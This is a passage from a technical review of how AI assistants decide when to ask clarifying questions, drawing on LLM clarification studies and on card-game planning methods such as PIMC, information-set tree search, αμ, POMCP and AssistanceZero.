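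A *reply-simulating planner* predicts how the user might answer a message, updates its belief after each predicted answer, and then chooses what to do. This lets it distinguish a useful question from a pointless one.

### Answers that come too early

The best-known evidence concerns direct models. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one conversation, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how many snowballs Jay wants and how fast he makes them.

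The 15 models, from 2024 and early 2025, scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces across several messages than when they received it whole. Listing all the pieces in a single message restored 95% of the original performance, so splitting the instruction explained little of the drop by itself. The two models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

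In the programming and math tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer during the first fifth of the turns scored 30.9 out of 100, while those in which it waited until the last fifth scored 64.4. These conversations may also have differed in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problem. A separate experiment gives better evidence that early answers do harm. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the list of pieces in a fresh conversation but 76.6 when the same list came at the end of a long one, probably because its earlier answers had misled it.

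This is mainly a failure to revise, since the simulated user supplied the missing details whether or not the model asked. A wrong guess didn't directly lower the score, because the conversation continued until the model got the answer right or the user had nothing left to reveal.

Strategy fusion is a poor explanation for these early answers. A determinized planner overvalues delaying commitment, so it would ask before choosing a format. It could also treat an early answer as a draft, assuming that the details will turn up later, but in these conversations that assumption was correct.

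*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes that early assumptions are simply errors. It argues that the simulated users were unusually passive because they didn't correct assumptions a real person would have noticed. Rewriting the user's messages to clarify the intent recovered much of the lost performance.

### Agents that find the gap and go ahead

*ClarEval* (2026) tested coding agents and found that their most common failure in single-turn tasks was silently assuming an interpretation. For instance, an agent asked to "clean up" some data deletes every row with a missing value. The agent may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have noticed it and decided not to mention it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) therefore sorts research agents' responses into three groups: those that ask for clarification, those that state an assumption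 and proceed, and those that show no sign of having recognized the ambiguity.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn requests into database queries. The agent was told to explore the database, write a ranked list of clarifying questions, and ask them before submitting its query. It found useful questions and asked some of them, but then often submitted the query with others still on its list, so detection wasn't the main difficulty. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that the agent had become confident enough in one interpretation to stop asking. Submitting the query ended the task, so strategy fusion would have favored another question here too. Overconfidence, or losing track of the list, is a better explanation for the early submissions.

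Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, likewise blame agents' failure to track uncertainty about what the user wants. Their system adds and removes candidate goals as the conversation develops, and uses a language model to judge which are more likely. A language model then chooses the next action based on the likely goals. In shopping, household and coding tasks, this matched users' intentions better than relying on the conversation alone. The improvement supports their diagnosis because the system changes how the agent tracks possible goals but still lets a language model decide whether to ask.

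Strategy fusion is more plausible in long tasks, where an agent can do a lot of work before it has to commit. *LHAW* (2026) removes critical information from such tasks and records whether the agent starts important actions before asking about it. A goal-averaging planner would start before asking if the first steps suited every goal. But so would an agent that hadn't noticed the information was missing, and the record doesn't distinguish between the two.

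Sometimes the designers have told the agent to limit its questions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that asks about unclear requests before it makes a plan. Once it starts work, its instructions allow it to interrupt the user only after other attempts to complete the task have failed. The designers chose this wording through informal testing because they had no objective measure of the right time to interrupt.

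### What training rewards

Developers often train models on people's preferences between two replies. Suppose 60% of users who send a certain request want slides and 40% want a spreadsheet. If raters judge each reply by itself, 60% of them will find slides useful, but none will get a finished product from a clarifying question. A model trained on such ratings will learn to guess what the user wants instead of asking.

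*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) instead has simulated users answer the clarifying question, then has raters compare the model's final result with the direct answer. In the slides example, asking satisfies everyone and guessing satisfies 60%, so the training data favor the question. If both do equally well, the data favor the direct answer, which discourages needless questions.

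Training on isolated replies differs from strategy fusion because it leaves out later turns altogether. A planner with strategy fusion accounts for later turns but overestimates the information it will have by then. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in assistance games, which would also reward the whole interaction.

Other researchers directly reward agents for asking questions. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a language model as a judge to reward an agent for when it asks and what it asks. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026), trained to weigh the value of clarification, asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time. These methods show that models can learn to ask, which makes training a plausible cause of the original failure to ask. They don't prove it, because better training could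 also compensate for poor detection of vague instructions.

### Choosing a question by information or by benefit

A planner that simulates replies still needs a way to score questions. One common measure is *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce the entropy $H$ of the belief. If $b_{m,u}$ is the belief after the assistant sends message $m$ and the user replies $u$, the gain is

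$$H(b) - \sum_u P(u \mid m)\, H(b_{m,u})$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to agents' questions about hidden intent. The alternative is the *expected benefit* of the answer for the task:

$$\sum_u P(u \mid m) \max_a \sum_g b_{m,u}(g)\, R(a; g) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g b(g)\, R(a; g)$$

Information gain and expected benefit can rank questions differently. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that the user wants slides, and the right format is worth 10 points. It has no idea whether the user prefers blue or green charts, but the right color is worth only half a point. Asking about the format yields 0.72 bits of information and a benefit of 2 points. Asking about the color yields a full bit but only a quarter of a point. If asking a question loses 1 point, the assistant should ask about the format but not the color, even though the color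 question has the higher information gain.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a planner called REVOIR that uses expected benefit. When answering ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

1. A language model proposes five possible intentions and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It proposes five clarifying questions.
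3. For each question and each intention, it simulates the user's reply, updates the belief, writes an answer based on the *updated belief*, and estimates how good that answer would be.
4. It subtracts a penalty for long messages and asks the best question only if this beats answering immediately.

The planner avoids strategy fusion when it estimates the value of a question because the answer in step 3 depends on the updated belief, not on the sampled intention.

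Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with a version that maximized information gain. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's best correctness score was 0.553 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The information-gain version scored at most 0.540. With the largest message budget, it asked 9.1 questions and scored 0.536. Answering without asking questions scored 0.495, and a model that had seen the right answer but used its own words scored 0.619.

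REVOIR's advantage over ordinary prompting is less clear. The same small model, told only to reason and then ask or answer, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions, while REVOIR scored 0.544 with 3.95. The stronger GPT-5.4-mini, under ordinary prompting, asked very few questions and was less often correct than REVOIR. When allowed more reasoning, it usually asked even fewer questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether to ask.

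REVOIR had a larger advantage in simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Part of this advantage came from examples of other users' preferences. Without them, REVOIR satisfied about 50%.

*CONTRA* (2026) takes a related approach to programming requests. It generates many possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves.

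### When questions don't help

How much a clarifying question helps depends on what is missing or unclear. Using matching runs with complete instructions, *AM-Bench* (2026) estimated that clarification would raise task completion by 15.4 percentage points when the goal was unclear, 8.0 when context was missing or ambiguous, and 1.2 when a constraint was unclear. Clarifying constraints would mainly help agents comply with them, raising the compliance rate by 4.5 points.

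Asking more questions can also make things worse. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of underspecified software tasks, found that performance often leveled off or fell as assistants asked more questions, while users had more work to do. Some questions were also hard for users to answer. For example, a person who reports a bug may know what went wrong on the screen but not which part of the code to change.

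In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people build spreadsheets with two agents, one that started work immediately and one that first asked clarifying questions and proposed a plan. With the planning agent, participants spent less effort on later refinements and rated the experience more highly, but the final spreadsheets were not notably different. A study of this size could miss a small difference. The planning agent also let people edit the plan and run it in stages, so the questions may not explain why they preferred it.

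Both agents let users correct the result, which makes an early guess less risky. REVOIR takes this into account. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR with the small model needed 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation to score 0.57, while the information-gain version needed 6.9 to score 0.58. Of the methods tested with this model, only REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total when corrections were possible than when its first answer was final.

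An interruption can also make users less attentive to the next one. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) simulated a person who always decides correctly in familiar situations but only 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always right, but each unnecessary piece makes the person less likely to follow the next. Over 100 decisions, the person was correct 91% of the time when a POMDP planner withheld advice in familiar situations, compared with 85% with constant advice and 77% with none.

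The advantage over constant advice was smaller in Steyvers and Mayer's wider comparison, at 86.6% versus 83.6% with the same settings. It disappeared when the person made mistakes in at least 20% of familiar situations, because advice was then useful often enough to give every time. Steyvers and Mayer had no data from real people and studied advice rather than questions. If people react to questions in the same way, a needless question may also lead the user to ignore an important one later.

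### A test for strategy fusion

An experiment could isolate strategy fusion by giving two planners the same language model, belief, candidate messages and simulated replies. The only difference would be how each planner makes its later simulated choices. One, the goal-dependent planner, may choose the best action for the sampled goal, so it values a message $m$ with cost $C(m)$ at

$$\sum_g b(g) \max_a R(a; g) - C(m)$$

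The other, the belief-dependent planner, must choose a single action for the belief it would have after the reply:

$$\sum_u P(u \mid m) \max_a \sum_g b_{m,u}(g)\, R(a; g) - C(m)$$

The first formula leaves out the user's reply, so a planner using it can't distinguish good questions from bad ones. REVOIR would need only a small change, which is for step 3 to base each simulated answer on the sampled intention instead of the updated belief.

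The experiment needs two versions of each task. In the first version of the sales figures example, the assistant must either choose a format now or ask a question. The goal-dependent planner asks, but its question may be irrelevant, such as one about the weather. In the second version, the assistant can collect the figures first, and the same planner stops asking. The belief-dependent planner asks about the format in both versions. A loss that appears only when later choices may depend on the goal would be due to strategy fusion. If neither planner asks when it should, the likely causes are a wrong belief, a poor model of the user's replies or too high a penalty for questions. If both planners ask but the same model without a planner doesn't, the cause is more likely its training or instructions.

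The simulated replies must be as vague as real ones. A language model that plays the user after reading the sampled goal may state that goal outright, much as simulated partners in Hanabi acted on knowledge they shouldn't have had. Both planners would then learn the goal from any question, and the difference between them would disappear. The experiment should also score the questions separately from the finished work, as *SWE-Clar* (2026) does for coding agents, because a planner can ask good questions and still execute the task poorly. Adding miscommunication and changing intentions, as *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) does in its tests, would show whether the result holds with less cooperative users.

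For direct models, researchers could only compare behavior in the two versions of each task. If a model asked less often when it could do preparatory work first, the cause could be strategy fusion or just a habit of starting work.

No published study of language-model assistants appears to have made this comparison between planners. REVOIR and its information-gain version form beliefs the same way but score questions differently, and both base later choices on the updated belief. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) uses determinized planning in games whose rules a language model has written as code. The researchers expected a search that respects information sets to do better in a game about identifying hidden information, but they chose determinized planning because it let them reuse the software they had for games without hidden information.

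## Search methods that bar choices based on unavailable knowledge

Several fixes for determinized planning come from card-game research. They keep the method's fast solver for games without hidden information, but restrict the rest of the search so that at least the planner's next few moves cannot depend on facts it will not know. They differ in how many moves ahead the restriction applies and in what they assume about the other players.

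### Extended PIMC

The smallest change is to assume full knowledge only after $d$ moves, as in the algorithm of Arjonilla and colleagues introduced earlier. This *extended PIMC* works as follows:

1. Sample a world that fits what the player knows.
2. Play $d$ random moves in it, and record in a small game tree what each player would have observed.
3. Estimate the value of the resulting position as if nothing were hidden, and add it to the average for that position.
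4. Repeat until time runs out.
5. Solve the small tree with a method that has to choose the same move throughout an information set.

This removes strategy fusion from the first $d$ moves but not from later ones. It doesn't address non-locality, because the search still starts at the current position. The computation grows quickly with depth, because $|A|$ actions per move give up to $|A|^d$ sequences, and each needs enough samples for a reliable average.

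In Dark Chess, the program had 100 seconds to think and its opponent, ordinary PIMC, had one. The program won 80% of games with $d = 3$, 65% with $d = 2$ and 45% with $d = 1$. Since $d = 1$ is ordinary PIMC, having a hundred times as long to think did not help that method. Greater depth made no difference in Battleship or in a simple card game. Arjonilla and colleagues attribute this to both players seeing most of the moves in those games, which leaves fewer situations that a player can't tell apart.

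The gain from these methods depends on whether the hidden fact stays hidden until it is needed for a choice. The rule of thumb implies that an assistant should gain little, because user and assistant usually see each other's actions and only the goal is hidden. That rule can fail, as in the sales figures example, where every action is visible and determinized planning still loses 4 points.

The Dark Chess numbers are also limited evidence about strategy fusion. Both programs estimated positions by finishing the game with random moves, which are the same in every world. As in the Exploding Bomb game, ordinary PIMC then makes a different mistake from strategy fusion in the strict sense. Some of the improvement at $d = 3$ may come simply from planning two moves that the other version played at random.

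### How far the postponement must reach

When the job took two moves, collecting the figures and then choosing a format, $d = 2$ was enough to value going ahead correctly, at 5. Now suppose the assistant has to collect the figures, check them and draw charts before choosing the format. The user is still about to leave, so the assistant has to ask any question before it starts.

| Depth $d$ | Go ahead | Ask about the format | Ask about the weather |
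|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 |

Increasing the depth from 1 to 3 changes nothing, because the format choice is the fourth move. At $d = 4$ the planner no longer proceeds without asking a question, but it is indifferent between the useful question and the pointless one. Asking either makes the format choice the fifth move, which is beyond the search depth, so the planner again assumes that it will know the answer by then. It reliably asks about the format only at $d = 5$.

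The planner could search to a much smaller depth if the user stayed available. It recalculates before every move, so with $d = 2$ it would collect and check the figures, detect before drawing the charts that it would soon have to guess, and ask then. The search must be deep enough to cover the steps between the last chance to ask and the choice that depends on the answer. There are few such steps for a robot arm and many for an assistant that receives one message and works alone for an hour. If each step allows five actions and five observable user responses, five steps already produce nearly ten million sequences.

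### Information-set tree search

Cowling, Powley and Whitehouse (2012), in *Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoid fixing a depth in advance. Goodman's Hanabi program, which re-deals the partner's hand, builds on their method. It grows a single tree with one node for all the situations that look the same to the player, instead of a separate tree for each world. Each simulated game goes as follows:

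1. Sample a world.
2. Move down the tree using only moves that are legal in that world, and favor moves that have done well or that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a node and finish the game with random moves.
4. Use the result to update the averages along the path.

In step 2, the search picks the move with the highest value of

$$\bar{x} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}}$$

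where $\bar{x}$ is the move's average result, $m$ is how often the search has tried it, and $n$ is how often it was *available*. The usual formula counts every visit to the position instead. A move that is legal in one world out of a hundred would then always look neglected, and the search would try it nearly every time it came up.

In the sales example, users who want slides and users who want a spreadsheet share a node once the figures are ready. Choosing slides there scores 10 in half the simulations and 0 in the rest, so going ahead without asking averages 5, however many steps the work takes. But the search needs enough simulations to find that asking is better. At first it finishes each simulation with random moves, which don't depend on the user's answer, so asking averages about 4 and going ahead about 5. The average for asking rises toward 9 only after the tree has separate branches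 for the two answers and the search has learned which format goes with each.

The simplest form of the method still lets the planner react to opponent moves it couldn't have observed, because each move gets its own branch. Merging moves that look the same to the planner fixes this, but then the simulated opponent picks among them at random. Cowling and colleagues' most elaborate version avoids both problems by keeping a separate tree for each player. They tested all three versions on a game in which players try to get four marks in a row without seeing each other's marks. The version with separate trees did better than determinized search, and the other two did worse.

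Their other results are mixed. In *Lord of the Rings: The Confrontation*, a board game with concealed pieces, the version with separate trees did better than determinized search on both sides and won 30 of 64 games against people of intermediate to expert skill. Some of that advantage comes from searching deeper rather than from avoiding strategy fusion, because one shared tree uses simulations more efficiently. In the Chinese card game Dou Di Zhu, where one player faces two partners, information-set search won 42.3% of games and determinized search won 43.6%, compared with 56.5% for a program that could see all the cards.

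Cowling and colleagues then sorted the 5,000 Dou Di Zhu deals. On the 1,421 deals where the all-seeing program clearly beat determinized search, information-set search beat it too. On most of the others, information-set search did slightly worse than determinized search. They suggest that the shared tree may need too many branches, because it has to include every move an opponent could make with any possible hand. Sorting the deals this way may exaggerate the pattern, because deals on which determinized search was unlucky were more likely to be put in the group where it looked weak.

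The method doesn't infer anything from the other players' past moves, and like PIMC it samples only worlds that fit the searcher's private knowledge. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave illustrate the problem in *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* with a small game of Liar's Dice. A player who has rolled a one considers claiming to have a two. Every sampled world contains the one, so the simulated opponent always calls the lie, and the program never bluffs. A real opponent soon learns to trust its claims. To correct this, they also sample some worlds that the searcher knows are false but the opponent thinks are possible. An assistant has no reason to bluff, but it needs the same correction to predict what a user will do before reading an email that the assistant has already read.

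### Recursive Monte Carlo search

*Recursive Monte Carlo search for imperfect information games* (Furtak and Buro, 2013) keeps PIMC's outer calculation but replaces its solver with a complete card-playing program. This program plays out each sampled deal, choosing every player's card using only what that player can see. It also uses PIMC, so it samples further deals of its own for each card. Furtak's skat program uses this technique.

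As with SPARTA's blueprint, players without special knowledge could achieve the simulated scores. In the sales example, if the simulated assistant goes ahead without asking, it has to guess the format, so that choice is worth 5. If it asks first, it uses the answer and earns 9. One level of recursion is enough here, however many preparation steps come first.

But the simulated assistant is still a determinized planner and will make the same mistakes. Suppose the user can answer a message only after the assistant collects the figures and before it checks them. The simulated assistant would not ask then, because it values going ahead at 10 and asking at 9. The outer search therefore values collecting the figures at only 5, and the real assistant writes the plain document for 6 points. If it had collected the figures, it would have run a new search before checking them, asked the user, and earned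 9. A second level of recursion would correct this.

Bouzy and colleagues tested the method on 100 bridge deals, with each side playing both directions. The recursive program took 0.58 more tricks per deal than PIMC, with a standard error of about 0.15. It did better on 49 deals, equally well on 35 and worse on 16. This result came from the best of many combinations of sample sizes, so it is probably a little high, but neighboring combinations still gained 0.4 to 0.6 tricks per deal. PIMC had stopped improving at about 100 sampled deals.

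The recursive version takes far more computation than PIMC. PIMC needs $nA$ solved deals to choose a card, with $n$ samples and $A$ legal cards, while the recursive version needs on the order of $n^2A^2L$, where $L$ is the number of cards left to play. With 100 samples at each level, one deal took 12 hours. Bouzy and colleagues also tried more levels in a small version of bridge with five cards per player, starting from players who move at random. The gains over PIMC were 0.10, 0.20 and 0.16 tricks with one, two and three levels, so they concluded that gains don't accumulate with further recursion.

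### αμ and its lists of results

The repairs so far score each option by one number, its average. The αμ algorithm of Cazenave and Ventos instead stores a list of results, one for each world, such as (1, 1, 0) for a plan that wins in Worlds 1 and 2 and loses in World 3. Vector minimaxing also stored such lists, but it kept only one at each position, while αμ keeps every list that might still be useful.

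One list *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. The search discards dominated lists, and the remaining lists form a *Pareto front*. At the planner's turn, αμ pools the lists from all its moves. At the opponent's turn, it pairs every list from one branch with every list from the other. Like vector minimaxing, it then takes the lower result in each world, as if the opponent knew everything.

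Suppose the opponent can move to position F, where the planner's options are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0), or to position G, where they are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). There are four ways to plan for both:

| | (1, 1, 0) at G | (1, 0, 1) at G |
|---|---|---|
| **(0, 1, 1) at F** | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| **(1, 1, 0) at F** | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

The list (1, 1, 0) dominates (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so the front is (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If the worlds are equally likely, the plan with list (1, 1, 0) wins two thirds of the time. αμ still keeps (0, 0, 1), because an earlier choice by the opponent might turn Worlds 1 and 2 into losses, leaving only World 3 to win.

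This happens in the three-world example of non-locality. Merging the options at D, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with the one at E, (1, 0, 0), gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). αμ therefore finds the right move at D, which vector minimaxing had already discarded.

αμ removes both faults if it searches every possible deal to the end of the game and the defenders really do see all the cards. In practice, it samples deals, looks ahead a few of its own moves and then uses an ordinary solver. When it looks only one move ahead, it is the same as PIMC. Looking three moves ahead with 20 sampled deals raised the time per card from 0.1 to 18.7 seconds, and shortcuts reduced this to 1.2 seconds. On 500 evenly balanced deals, the share of contracts made rose from 60.2% to 62.0%, too small a difference to mean much by itself.

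*Optimizing αμ* (Cazenave, Legras and Ventos, 2021) reports a larger test that compared αμ with PIMC and with WBridge5, a former computer bridge champion, on 10,000 deals where declarer had to win every trick. Each program played the same deals against the same defenders. For deals where only one of the two programs being compared made the contract, the table shows how often it was αμ.

| Defenders | αμ against PIMC | αμ against WBridge5 |
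|---|---|---|
| PIMC | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| WBridge5 | 56.9% | 42.8% |
| A program that sees every card | 64.7% | 69.7% |

αμ and PIMC had different results on only 467 to 757 of the deals, so αμ's advantage over all 10,000 comes to roughly one percentage point. Adding more sampled deals did not let PIMC catch up. αμ did best when its assumption about the defenders was true, and it lost to WBridge5 when WBridge5 was also defending. Cazenave and colleagues report a likely reason from that program's author: as declarer, WBridge5 partly models the defenders as playing the way it would. An accurate model of the other players was worth more than careful planning against all-knowing ones.

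### MAPLE and AlphaZero-style search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, guides its tree search with a neural network that estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising. Running the network takes most of the time. This makes information-set search slow, because every simulation uses a new world and the network has to run again at each step down the tree. $N$ simulations with an average depth of $D$ need $N \times D$ runs.

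In MAPLE, Li and colleagues draw $k$ possible positions once, before the search begins, and let them all share one tree. Each simulation plays the same sequence of moves in all $k$ positions and drops any position where a move is illegal. The network then evaluates those that are left, and the new node gets the average:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} v_w$$

Here $W$ is the set of remaining positions and $v_w$ is the network's estimate for position $w$. This takes at most $N \times k$ runs, the same as PIMC, and the programmer chooses $k$.

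Li and colleagues compared MAPLE with an AlphaZero-style program that uses PIMC, with both programs using five sampled positions. In Phantom Go, where players can't see the opponent's stones, MAPLE was 291 Elo points stronger. It won 88% of its games against a common set of opponents, compared with 59% for the PIMC program. In Dark Hex, a similar game about connecting two sides of a board, MAPLE was 136 points stronger.

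Much of this gain came from better sampling. MAPLE uses a second network to pick the five most plausible positions out of 50. When it drew positions at random instead, its lead over the PIMC version fell to 146 points in Phantom Go, and in Dark Hex it was 54 points weaker than that version. The shared tree alone therefore accounts for about half the gain in Phantom Go and none of it in Dark Hex. Li and colleagues do not settle how much strategy fusion MAPLE removes.

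Beyond the edge of the tree, MAPLE averages over worlds as PIMC does, but its network was trained on the results of games between players with hidden information. For the sales example, such training data would include many wrong guesses by assistants, so the network should rate "figures ready, user wants slides" at about 5, whereas a perfect solver would rate it 10.

### Why a user is not an informed opponent

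αμ's caution is reasonable at the bridge table, but with a user it can do harm. Applied to the sales example with points in place of wins, αμ treats the user's reply to a question as an opponent's move. After either reply, the assistant can make slides, for results of (9, −1), or a spreadsheet, for (−1, 9). The sensible plan is to make whatever the user names. But αμ takes the lower result in each world, which gives (−1, −1), because an informed opponent would always name the wrong format. The best plan it can find ignores the reply and averages 4. Going ahead is worth 5 and the plain document 6, so the assistant writes the plain document and never asks.

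A programmer can prevent this by declaring that a user who wants slides can only say "slides". αμ then ignores the impossible replies and correctly values the question at 9. This amounts to writing a model of the user by hand, which is harder when the behavior is less clear-cut than a direct answer.

When the user shares the assistant's payoff, the natural change is to take the *higher* result in each world. In the letter example, working alone gives 8 for A-users and 2 for B-users. After a handover, proofreading gives 10 for A-users and 0 for B-users, while translating gives 0 for A-users and 10 for B-users.

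| Assistant's plan | Lower result in each world | Average | Higher result in each world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofread | (8, 0) | 4.8 | (10, 2) | 6.8 |
| Translate | (0, 2) | 0.8 | (8, 10) | 8.8 |

The search chooses proofreading when it uses the lower results but finds the better arrangement when it uses the higher ones. This is because each user responds to the assistant's plan, as in Malik and colleagues' planner.

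Taking the higher result also has a weakness, because it assumes that users know the plan. As with the red and blue buttons, a reversed code would score just as well. An assistant that made slides when the user said "spreadsheet" and a spreadsheet when the user said "slides" would also get 9 in both worlds. Using a model that predicts what people actually say makes the ordinary code score higher.

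Such a model also makes the search easier because only one decision maker remains. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024), in *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, prove that the best plan can then be found in time proportional to the size of the game tree times the number of types the other player might be. For an assistant, these types are the goals the human might have. Finding the best fixed plan against a fully informed opponent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

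They also show what excessive caution can cost. In a small game in which the opponent has five equally likely types, the best fixed plan wins only two times in five against an opponent who knows everything. Another plan wins every time if the opponent follows a certain predictable pattern, but as rarely as one time in five otherwise. If $p$ is the probability that the opponent abandons the pattern and does whatever hurts most, the riskier plan is better when

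$$(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{5}p > \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{2}{5}p$$

that is, when $p$ is below $5/7$. The right-hand side is the cautious plan, which wins half the time against the predictable opponent. Even a model that is wrong more often than right can beat planning for the worst case, and a user who departs from an assistant's model will seldom do so in the most damaging way possible.

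## Planning over beliefs, histories and joint policies

An assistant with a model of how its user responds can plan on a tree of *histories*. A history is the sequence of the assistant's actions and observations so far. It doesn't include the user's goal, so situations that look the same to the assistant share one node, and the assistant can have only one plan there. Most practical belief-space planners work this way, because each history determines a belief.

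### Searching a tree of histories

The best-known algorithm of this kind is POMCP, short for partially observable Monte Carlo planning, which Silver and Veness introduced in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). For an assistant, each simulation would go as follows:

1. Draw a goal from the current belief.
2. Move down the tree. At each node, choose the assistant's action from the average results stored there, with a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. A simulator that knows the drawn goal then produces the user's response, which determines the next node.
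3. On reaching a new history, add a node and finish the simulation with a simple rule, such as random actions.
4. Update the averages along the path, and store the drawn goal at each node on it.

The drawn goal affects the simulated user's behavior and the final score, but it doesn't directly affect the assistant's choices, which depend on averages over all the goals that led to the same history. As in information-set tree search, this prevents strategy fusion, as long as the rule in step 3 doesn't use the goal either. If it did, the planner would again evaluate plans as if the assistant always chose the correct format whenever that choice lay beyond the edge of the tree.

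The stored goals also provide the next belief. In the kitchen example, suppose the search simulates the same robot action 1,000 times, starting from even odds. About 300 simulated users who want pancakes and 100 who want bread will reach for the milk. If the real user also reaches for the milk, the robot moves to that node, where pancakes are the goal in 75% of the stored samples, which matches Bayes' rule.

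Silver and Veness prove that the estimates converge to the optimal values if the belief is correct and the task has a limited number of steps. More simulations therefore remove the error, unlike in determinized planning.

"Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs" tested POMCP on Rocksample, a task in which a robot must find out which rocks are valuable and sample them. In a version with 247,808 states, POMCP scored 20.0 with one second per move. A planner that simulated each possible move without building a tree scored 8.7. In Battleship, with about $10^{18}$ states, the tree helped only slightly. Neither planner let its simulated moves depend on the hidden state, so these comparisons show the benefit of planning later moves but do not measure strategy fusion.

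### When no two observations are the same

A tree of histories prevents strategy fusion only if different goals can lead to the same node. In *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017), Sunberg and Kochenderfer studied robots whose sensor readings can take any value in a range. No two simulations of such a robot produce exactly the same reading, so each node after the first step contains a single sampled state, and the search plans from there as if that state were certain. Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a version of POMCP converges to the QMDP value in this case. *Sparse tree search optimality guarantees in POMDPs with continuous observation spaces* (2019) makes the same argument about another tree search.

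Users' written replies could cause the same problem, because two simulated users will rarely choose the same words. Suppose the sales assistant asks about the weather. A simulated user who wants slides writes "gray, but no rain yet", and one who wants a spreadsheet writes "a bit cloudy". If each reply gets its own node, each node contains only one goal, and the simulated assistant always picks the right format. The weather question then scores 9 points, the same as asking about the format.

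Sunberg and Kochenderfer solve this by keeping several possible states at each node and weighting them by how likely each was to produce the observation. Both kinds of user are about equally likely to write "a bit cloudy", so each goal keeps a weight of one half and the weather question gets its true value of 4. A reply of "slides, please" shifts nearly all the weight to slides, so the question about the format is still worth 9. In simulations, their two weighted algorithms succeeded on problems where earlier methods failed.

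REVOIR, the planner for clarifying questions, weights possible intentions in a similar way, using a language model's ratings. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues chose ratings over the model's raw text probabilities because typos and message length can distort those probabilities. They consider existing solvers for POMDPs and assistance games unusable when goals and actions are in natural language, so REVOIR plans only one step ahead. It assumes it will act right after the next answer, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together.

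### How AssistanceZero plans without knowing the goal

Laidlaw and colleagues applied history-based planning to a much larger assistance game, set in the building game Minecraft. The user and the assistant build a house together, but only the user sees the plan. They build in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, including air. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. The assistant can't ask questions. It has more than 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any given moment. The goal can be any of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 goals.

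Their program, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which needs to know the reward and the next position for every move it considers. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the hidden goal, and so does the user's next action. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict both. The network takes the history as input and has four outputs:

- The *policy* gives the probability of choosing each assistant action.
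- The *value* estimates the total future reward.
- The *goal prediction* gives, for every cell, the probability of each block type in the finished house.
- The *user prediction* gives the probability of each possible next action by the user.

At a history $h$, the search picks an assistant action $a^R$ and draws a user action $a^H$ from the user prediction. Adding both to the history gives $h'$. The search then averages the reward over the goals predicted at $h'$:

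$$\hat{R}(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_g \hat{p}(g \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; g)$$

The program can compute this without listing all the houses, because the points for a block depend only on what belongs in its cell. In practice, it scores the assistant's own block with the goal prediction from $h$, made before the user's action. The expected result is the same, since the assistant's action reveals nothing new about the goal, but the estimate is less noisy.

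Suppose a cell belongs to a wall with probability 0.7 and should otherwise stay empty. Placing a block there is worth $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ points in expectation. A determinized planner assumes that if it waits, it will later know whether the block belongs there and place it only if it does, so it values waiting at 0.7 points. In AssistanceZero's search, waiting is worth more than 0.4 points only if the user's next actions are likely to change the goal prediction, for example by extending the wall toward that cell. The simulated assistant can't act on a goal it hasn't inferred, because the policy and the value depend only on the history.

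AssistanceZero also avoids the problem of unique observations, because it doesn't store sampled goals at the nodes and the network can predict a range of possible houses even for a history that has never occurred.

Laidlaw and colleagues compare AssistanceZero's goal prediction to the learned beliefs in *Learned Belief Search*. In Hanabi, *Learned Belief Search* kept 55% of the benefit of exact search with about 36 times less computation, and 91% with about 5 times less. Both methods predict accurately only if the partner behaves as in training.

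### What the Minecraft experiments measured

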